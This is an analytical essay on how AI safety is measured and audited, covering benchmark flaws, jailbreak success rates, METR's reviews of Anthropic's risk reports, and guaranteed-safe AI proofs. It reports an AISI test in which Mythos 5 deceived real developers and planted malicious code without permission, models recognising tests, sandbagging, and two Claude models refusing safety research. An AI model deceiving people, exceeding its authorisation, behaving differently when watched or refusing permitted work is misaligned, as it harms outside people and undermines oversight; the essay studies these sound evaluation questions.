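Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the top three rows look much like further capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. A company could train a bigger model, see its truthfulness score rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

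Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a knowledge test. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

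A high correlation makes a rising score poor evidence that a company has done any particular work on safety. The score may still be accurate, since more capable models may well repeat fewer misconceptions. A low correlation does not show that a test is good. The models in the comparison are now more than two years old, and the figures might be different today.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that "safety" is several properties rather than one. It tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for underlying traits that would explain the scores. One trait accounted for 47% of the variation between models, and three together accounted for 77%. It calls the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. Two tests of refusing harmful requests agreed closely,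 with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with a test that rewards answering harmless requests that sound harmful.

An average of all eight scores would therefore count strictness several times and hide its drawbacks. The benchmarks' names were also an unreliable guide to what they measure. Do-Not-Answer, nominally a test of refusal, behaved more like the truthfulness test. The contextual-harm trait depends on only two benchmarks, the only two that software grades by matching text, so the trait may partly reflect the grading method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their labels summarise patterns in the data, and that the data do not clearly show whether there are two traits or three.

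### Questions that everyone passes

The same study shows why a benchmark wears out. It uses a formula from human exams, in which the chance P that a model passes a question depends on the model's ability θ, the question's difficulty b, and how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, a:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information a question gives about a model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and a measures how sharply the question distinguishes between models. For a given a, this is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. A question it passes 99% of the time gives about one twenty-fifth as much.

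Safety tests are prone to ceiling effects because most models now behave well on most questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that these effects are substantial. Capability tests have the same problem. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models score above 90% on a once-standard test of general knowledge.

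A saturated test, one that nearly every model passes, can still be useful. Nearly every new car passes its brake test, and that isn't considered a flaw in the test. Researchers who want to rank models need harder questions, but a regulator who wants a minimum standard may be content with a test that every model passes, provided that the models pass because they are safe.

A model may score well on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions and answers, by accident or on purpose. The score then partly measures memory. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret for this reason. It also forbids developers from tuning a system to refuse the benchmark's listed topics, and can permanently bar those who do. Gray Swan, a security company, also keeps the questions private for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests.

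Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because a tester has to send the developer every question. Ghosh and colleagues list this problem among the ways their benchmark could fail. Models can also search for the answers, as OpenAI's models apparently did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Right once or right every time

Testing each question only once can also make a model look safer than it is. Ghosh and colleagues note that a system's answers to the same prompt can vary because models generate text partly at random. If a model answers a prompt acceptably 97% of the time and each try is independent, it will give five acceptable answers in a row only 86% of the time.

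This matters for safety because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recorded one answer per question, with the models' randomness set to zero, which is sensible for comparing models but hides this kind of failure.

### Graders that disagree

When a benchmark uses AI graders, two graders may score the same answer differently, and one may consistently favour a particular model. American and Soviet scientists faced a similar difficulty in 1959, when they disagreed about which seismic stations to trust.

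*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measures how much this matters on general chat tests. It uses a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when differences between scores reflect only real differences between models. Asking more questions averages out the luck of which questions came up, but a grader's taste for certain models remains however many answers it reads. With unlimited questions, reliability can rise only to

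V ÷ (V + G/k)

where V is the variation from real differences between models, G is the variation from graders favouring different models, and k is the number of graders. For a test called AlpacaEval 2, the ceiling with one grader was about 0.71. By this formula, a second grader would raise it to about 0.83. On three of the four benchmarks in the study, two graders with 30 questions were more reliable than one grader could be with any number.

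AILuminate's panel is a sensible response to this problem, but Ghosh and colleagues still think grader error is the largest source of uncertainty in the benchmark's scores. One system's plausible scores can span more than one grade. In its notes on the later jailbreak test, MLCommons describes the graders' error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", which would include a decision to ban or license a model.

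### What a thousand clean answers prove

Even with perfect graders, a test can say little about rare failures. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of prompts and that testers draw n prompts independently and at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

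AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts for each hazard. If a system answers all 1,000 safely, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 0.3%. If a service received 100,000 requests a day for help with self-harm, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 harmful answers a day. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million prompts, testers would need about three million safe answers and no failures, which is 250 times the number of prompts in AILuminate's whole official set.

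Even a perfect run on one hazard could not show that a system's true failure rate was as low as the 0.1% MLCommons sets for its top grade. Grader error, by contrast, can make a system look less safe than it is. If the panel wrongly rejected two in every thousand acceptable answers, a flawless system would score 0.2% and miss the top grade, which may be one reason no system has earned it.

The formula also treats each prompt as independent evidence. MLCommons let its contractors write some prompts as variations on others, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well. If 1,000 prompts were 100 ideas in ten wordings each, and the wordings of each idea always passed or failed together, the bound would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

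### When an attacker picks the question

The bound holds only if future prompts resemble the test prompts. An attacker searches for the few wordings that work, so the attacker's prompts will not resemble them. A model might fail on only one prompt in ten million and still be unsafe if someone can find that prompt in an afternoon and post it online. The test-ban negotiators faced the same problem with cavity decoupling. They could not use statistics on ordinary earthquakes and explosions to estimate how often they would miss a deliberately muffled bomb.

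Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by the company PRISM Eval in which software revised its attacks after each attempt. The attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A technique that worked on one model often failed on another, so a fixed list of attacks may miss the ones that work on a given model.

In MLCommons' jailbreak test, 35 of 39 unnamed systems received a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use, and six of them fell by two grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the drop affected every model tested, but four kept their grades.

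Gray Swan publishes more recent figures on the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would need fewer tries, but companies can notice and block someone who keeps trying.

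FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models by measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

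The price of breaking a model is perhaps the closest equivalent in these tests to a kiloton, since everyone understands the unit and a regulator could write a minimum into a rule. But unlike an explosion's yield, the measured price depends on the testers' skill. When FAR.AI breaks a model for $300, that shows only that breaking it costs at most $300. When testers fail to break a model, a better attacker might still succeed, and the price can fall as soon as someone publishes a new method.

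### The argument from incapability

For several years, developers could largely avoid these problems with the simpler argument that if a model cannot help make a weapon, it does not matter how cleverly somebody asks. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, describes how companies implicitly relied on low scores in this way, since a model that failed a biology quiz was unlikely to be much use to a bioterrorist.

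AILuminate tests good behaviour by looking for failures among things the model can do, whereas a dangerous-capability test looks for the ability itself. A model's failure on a capability test was reassuring if the testers had tried hard enough to draw the ability out. That result covered both rare misbehaviour and determined attackers, because no prompt could extract knowledge the model did not have.

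The argument that models are safe because they lack dangerous skills weakened as models improved. LAB-Bench, a test of laboratory skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in experimental instructions, against about 79% for human experts. The strong negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found on the weapons benchmark were consistent with this trend, since more capable models knew more that could be misused. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year. By the time OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cyber rating, the company could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked hacking skill.

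A high score on a knowledge test removes one reason for thinking a model safe, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than answering questions. A low score is less reassuring than it used to be, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. Low scores still support a claim of safety for weak models, and for particular skills that even strong models lack.

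Where it fails, developers have to show that their safeguards work. They can test whether a model refuses, or run what Shlegeris calls a control evaluation, in which they assume the model is trying to defeat its safeguards. People devise attacks on the model's behalf, and testers check whether any succeed. Shlegeris compares this to a bank that expects a few of its tellers to be dishonest and designs its procedures so that they cannot easily steal.

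*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a chemistry benchmark, developed with an American government centre, for cases where the same answer could support either legitimate research or an attack. Deciding when to refuse is difficult in these cases because the model has to recognise harmful intent without obstructing ordinary chemists. Weapons inspectors had similar trouble judging what a fermenter was for, and a model usually has only the user's words to judge purpose by.

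### Faults that critics can find

Duan defends even bad benchmarks on the grounds that critics can find their faults, and there is now some evidence for this. Because the questions and scoring rules were available to examine, Ren and colleagues could show that truthfulness scores correlated with general ability. Nobody could run such an analysis on an expert's private judgement that a model seems safe enough.

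Criticism has also led to repairs. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the builders of AILuminate's 2024 forerunner found a series of problems that could give users a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0. The list of problems has since grown into a method for scoring other benchmarks. *BenchMIRT*, from the American research institute Ai2, can audit a benchmark question by question to find which abilities it draws on.

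Better statistics can also make outside testing cheap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they could estimate a model's score on several benchmarks from about ten questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. A small auditor could afford to do this every week. The short test would have every flaw of the long one, and it could not put an upper limit on the rate of a rare failure, which takes thousands of answers.

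Repairing a benchmark makes it harder to use in law. MLCommons requires anyone who publishes results from a withdrawn version to call them obsolete, so a law could not simply name a grade and leave it there for ten years, as the 1974 treaty did with its 150-kiloton limit. Regulators would need a way to adopt each new version, and somebody would have to decide whether "Good" on the new test was stricter than "Good" on the old one.

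The defence is weaker for the parts of a benchmark that stay secret. Outsiders cannot check AILuminate's official prompts for bad questions or see how the benchmark combines its graders' verdicts. If MLCommons published both, critics could check its work, but developers could train their models to pass the test.

Developers have also often not supplied the scores that critics need. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. AILuminate was meant to change that by testing the major systems in the same way. Yet on a later results page, MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but are missing from the results because the companies had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the models out.

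## Outside examiners of Anthropic's models in 2026

A benchmark shows only how a model answers set questions, and a company can refuse to let anyone run one. An examiner who works with the company can also ask how the company trained the model, how the model behaves in daily use internally, and what has already gone wrong. Two outside bodies got some of this access to Anthropic's Claude models in 2026: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI calls its work with Anthropic voluntary, and METR works under agreements that Anthropic signs.

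### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do serious harm unnoticed. Three are about how the models are disposed to behave. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows of, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and it thinks severe misalignment that is present everywhere is very unlikely. Two more are about safeguards, such as software that checks records of what the models do inside the company. The remaining two are that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building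 in misalignment is low.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on this argument on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the text, but it cut nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

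METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but it credited this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk.

How long a low risk estimate will hold depends partly on why it is low. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, a 10% chance of being able to act on it unnoticed, and a 40% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.2%. If a more capable successor has a 90% chance of being able to act unnoticed, the risk rises to 1.8%, nine times as high, even though the safeguards and alignment training are as good as before.

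The evidence about capability was also limited. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5, one of the two models at the centre of the Risk Report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that were beyond every public model METR had evaluated, though it made poor choices in open-ended research. The tasks were too easy to measure the upper limit of its abilities. METR reasonably judged, from the general trend in AI progress and a little information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

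In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage the company's work. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, might have weakened the alignment assessment. Anthropic accepts the point in principle, and its August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

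In a second review, in May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a major field, supported the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

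### The evidence that stayed private

For the October review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public Risk Report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. This is a single case, but it shows that redaction can bias a conclusion as well as make it less certain.

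Anthropic withheld more from the public as it gave METR more access. In March it gave METR a version of its sabotage report that included five passages cut from the public one, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR had also begun a pilot assessment of four companies, including Anthropic, in February. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. By the autumn Anthropic was sharing far more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

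METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They cannot evaluate the missing evidence themselves, however. This matters because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

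METR disagreed with Anthropic over this kind of judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The company had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. As with OpenAI's rule on long-range autonomy, the developer had written the threshold itself, and an informed outsider could not be certain whether the models had crossed it.

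The US Air Force kept its seismology secret in the late 1950s, and its overestimate of Soviet earthquakes went uncorrected for several years. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, wants AI examiners to avoid this by publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an examiner was not lying, but not that its judgement was sound, and they could tell a demanding examiner from a friendly one. Rival companies would also learn safety methods in enough detail to copy them.

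Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some evidence because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The effect of disclosure could depend on the document. A description of how monitors work might help other companies to be careful, while a measurement of how much faster AI makes research might show them where to invest. Documents that would do both are harder to judge, and under the present terms Anthropic decides what to withhold.

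Cotra has a more basic objection to much of the talk about auditing, which is that company claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would have outsiders investigate first, as scientists do, and help write standards later. One of Anthropic's claims about hidden misalignment, for example, uses the phrase "somewhat unlikely". METR can find the evidence for that claim inadequate, but no observation would clearly show the claim to be false.

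### Nineteen actions against real targets

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one of its tests of AI models went wrong in July 2026. On July 28, during a routine evaluation of hacking skill, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems. AISI reviewed 122 runs of the test and found ten in which AI agents had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

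The Record reported that an agent, without any human telling it to, invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the developer who received the code refused it and that AISI has found no resulting harm.

The test conditions were unusual. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off the filters that block hacking, and not told them to stay off the internet. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive attempts. AISI had also assumed that a model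 with alignment training did not need to be told explicitly not to deceive people.

The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in ordinary work, because Anthropic supplies the model by invitation, mainly for defensive security, and few customers will give it an impossible hacking task with no rules. The finding is more useful for refuting the belief, which AISI's own staff held before July, that alignment training alone would keep such a model from deceiving real people during a test.

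The test's score would not have revealed any of this, because it measured whether the agents solved the tasks. AISI discovered this behaviour from its network traffic, then searched about 40,000 transcripts of older evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which Anthropic had reported on July 30, in which Claude models reached real computer systems because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured. It distinguishes these from the British case, where AISI had connected the model on purpose. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its three incidents over eight weeks. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees, whom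 Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic at first told Axios that the British incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely. By the end of August, it was analysing both the British incident and its own in depth.

AISI could not tell at first "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", or how far it believed the whole scenario was fictional. If the model thought it was playing a game, the incident would be poor evidence about how it treats people it knows to be real. AISI therefore replayed the scenario and published the results on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

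This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, though it may not have believed what the researchers told it. Mythos 5 could often recognise the harm and attack anyway, which also shows the limits of tests that score a model on recognising what is wrong, such as the ethics benchmark that Ren and colleagues studied.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may reflect a real improvement, or the newer models may be better at noticing a test and behaving well in it.

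### When the model suspects a test

In April 2026 AISI reported on whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. The Opus version suggested unprompted that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could tell a test from real use, which makes their good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

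A capability test can still work when a model suspects it is being tested, because a model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. In earlier work on Claude models, AISI explained that alignment evaluations are harder because they are meant to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. The tester creates an artificial chance and assumes that the model will treat a real one the same way.

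In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. Let s be the share of test cases in which it does suspect one, and r the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not. The tester then observes a rate of

(1 − s) × r

If, for example, s is 0.96 and r is 5%, the tester sees misbehaviour in only 0.2% of cases. A clean result is also much weaker evidence. If 960 of a thousand clean cases are uninformative, the remaining 40 show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, rather than the 0.3% that a thousand informative cases would support.

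The true position is probably better, because a model may consider that it is being tested, dismiss the idea, and behave as usual. But testers may also underestimate s, since a model may not voice every suspicion. Suspicion can also bias a result the other way, because a model that takes a scenario for a harmless exercise may do things it would not do to real people. AISI's replay was meant to check for this possibility.

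Part of the difficulty is that tests can be recognized as tests. In another experiment, described in April, AISI put an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

An AI model may behave better when it is being observed. Test-ban monitors did not have this problem with rock, because hot rock under Nevada weakened a seismic wave by the same amount whether or not anyone was recording it. A cheating government could react to the seismometers by muffling a test in a cavity, but the cavity was costly to dig, and physicists could measure the effect with small charges. A model can change its behavior without any such construction, and nobody knows how large the change could be.

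AI researchers have something like those experimental charges in auditing games, where one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. AISI has used such a game to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic's Risk Report also draws on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. A fault planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, which is a weakness of this kind of calibration.

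Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company are another source of evidence, because the model really is in use, even if it suspects a test. METR found that the monitoring of these records was weaker than the public evidence had suggested. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed problems that make such evidence harder to rely on. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the document, lists among them a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored, and training that exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. If a grader affects what a model writes in its reasoning, the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to why the model acted.

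AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight* in May 2026. The paper draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities to describe how models may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate as they improve.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

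At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of existing practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. METR's September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, appears to be an example of AAL-1. METR relied primarily on Anthropic's scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and what METR already knew about earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own.

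AAL-2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which drew on extensive private data, seems to have come closest to meeting it.

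At AAL-3 the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything significant. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund the research that would make them feasible.

The United States and the Soviet Union each assumed that the other might lie, and they designed their arms-control monitoring accordingly. This scale fully addresses that possibility only at its top level. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can catch a company's errors, as METR caught the miscounted survey answer, but offers limited protection against a company determined to mislead. Even AAL-4 is defined by what it rules out about the company, and a completely honest developer could still be mistaken about its model.

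### Access, time and money

Anthropic changed its terms for METR in the autumn, after its chief executive committed the company in September to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept the right to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. The October 20 review followed the older terms, although it came out after this announcement.

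| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Company data, one interview, ten working days of testing | Could review and edit |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact |
| Research acceleration, November 5 | Extensive private data | Could redact non-public information |

Access is of little use to outside examiners unless they can repeat a test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators' methods vary too much to compare their results, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Solaiman added that an agent depends on the software around the model, so an examiner who tests only the model may underestimate the agent.

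Time and computing power affect the measurement. AISI has found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computation changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An auditor with ten days and a small budget is therefore likely to underestimate a model's capability, which is most dangerous when the claim of safety rests on that capability being limited. Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want its conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in October, seven weeks after it had assessed Mythos 5.1.

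An auditor has a reason to please a company that pays it, and Duan raised this worry about certifiers competing for clients. METR did its Mythos 5.1 work under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. A paper by Brundage and colleagues also proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It calls for a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so some of these rules would apply to their own employer.

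SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

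METR's published criticism is evidence that it is not simply a friendly reviewer. It called a central part of Anthropic's safety case far from adequate and reported that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. But in May, October and November it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Repeated favourable verdicts are to be expected if the risk was low, but also if the examiners' methods could not detect a high risk.

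Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation. Companies that signed a White House accord this year have also pledged to work with outside auditors. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and what should guarantee their access.

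## Mathematical proof as a safety standard

METR's readers have to trust its judgement of evidence that Anthropic keeps private. A mathematical proof doesn't require such trust, because anyone can check every step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should supply either a proof that the system stays within a stated limit or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not.

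Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testers can always miss a fault that an adversary later finds. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. The rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. This example supports theory more than proof, because structural engineers still calculate estimates rather than guarantees, as Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024).

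A guaranteed safe system depends on three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes in that model are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or a bound on the probability that it fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and software that automatically hunts for failures is at level 4. Only levels 8 to 10 give what they consider strong guarantees.

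### Keeping a tank below 50 degrees

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a tank of liquid that must never exceed 50°C. Each minute it reads the temperature, T, and sets the heater's power, u, anywhere from 0 (off) to 1 (full). An engineer writes this world model for the temperature a minute later:

T(next) = T + 4u − 0.1(T − 20) + w

Full power adds 4 degrees a minute. The tank loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's 20 degrees, and w stands for draughts and other small effects. The model assumes only that w never adds more than half a degree. Researchers call a model like this a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything that can happen, even if it also allows for things that never will.

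The specification is that T stays at or below 50. Full power would eventually push the tank past that, so its safety depends on the controller. Suppose the verifier establishes that the controller always turns the heater off at 45 degrees or above. If the controller is a neural network, the verifier has to show this for every possible reading from 45 to 50, including those nobody has tried. The rest of the proof has two cases:

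- Below 45 degrees the heater may be at full power, so the next temperature is at most 0.9 × 45 + 2 + 4 + 0.5 = 47.
- From 45 to 50 degrees the heater is off, so the next temperature is at most 0.9 × 50 + 2 + 0.5 = 47.5.

A tank that starts at or below 50 degrees therefore never goes above 50. The proof holds whatever the AI does below 45 degrees, so nobody needs to understand how the AI chooses its actions.

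The proof does not cover a heater switch that jams on. If the switch jammed with the tank at 45 degrees, the temperature would pass 50 in the fourth minute, although the proof would still be correct. A sensor that reads too low is also outside the model, though the engineer could add it, and this controller would tolerate an error of about 3 degrees. The proof also does not show that 50 was the right limit. A controller that never turned the heater on would also meet the specification, just as a chatbot that refused every request would get AILuminate's top grade.

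Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps implies that the real system stays safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per minute, the tank has at least a 59% chance of staying safe for a year. Somebody also has to estimate ε from observation, and by the rule that applies to error-free benchmark results, showing with 95% confidence that ε is that small would take about three million minutes without an error, or nearly six years.

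The proposal therefore includes a monitor that compares the readings with the model and hands control to a simpler backup if they don't match. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks the model.

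### Why a rival could accept the proof

Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be extremely hard. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so each government could write its own. A government could then accept a proof written by a rival's AI, because a false step would fail the check. Two sound checkers applying the same rules to the same proof would have to agree, whereas American and Soviet scientists disagreed in 1959 about the seismic records they shared.

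Proofs might also ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. A government could show that it had kept a rule, perhaps one about how it used its chips, without letting inspectors see anything else.

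The two sides would still have to agree on the world model and the specification, and they could argue over ε as those scientists argued over yields. Ammann now directs Britain's research programme on guaranteed safety and acknowledges in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proving. But these are written down, so a regulator can dispute a particular line.

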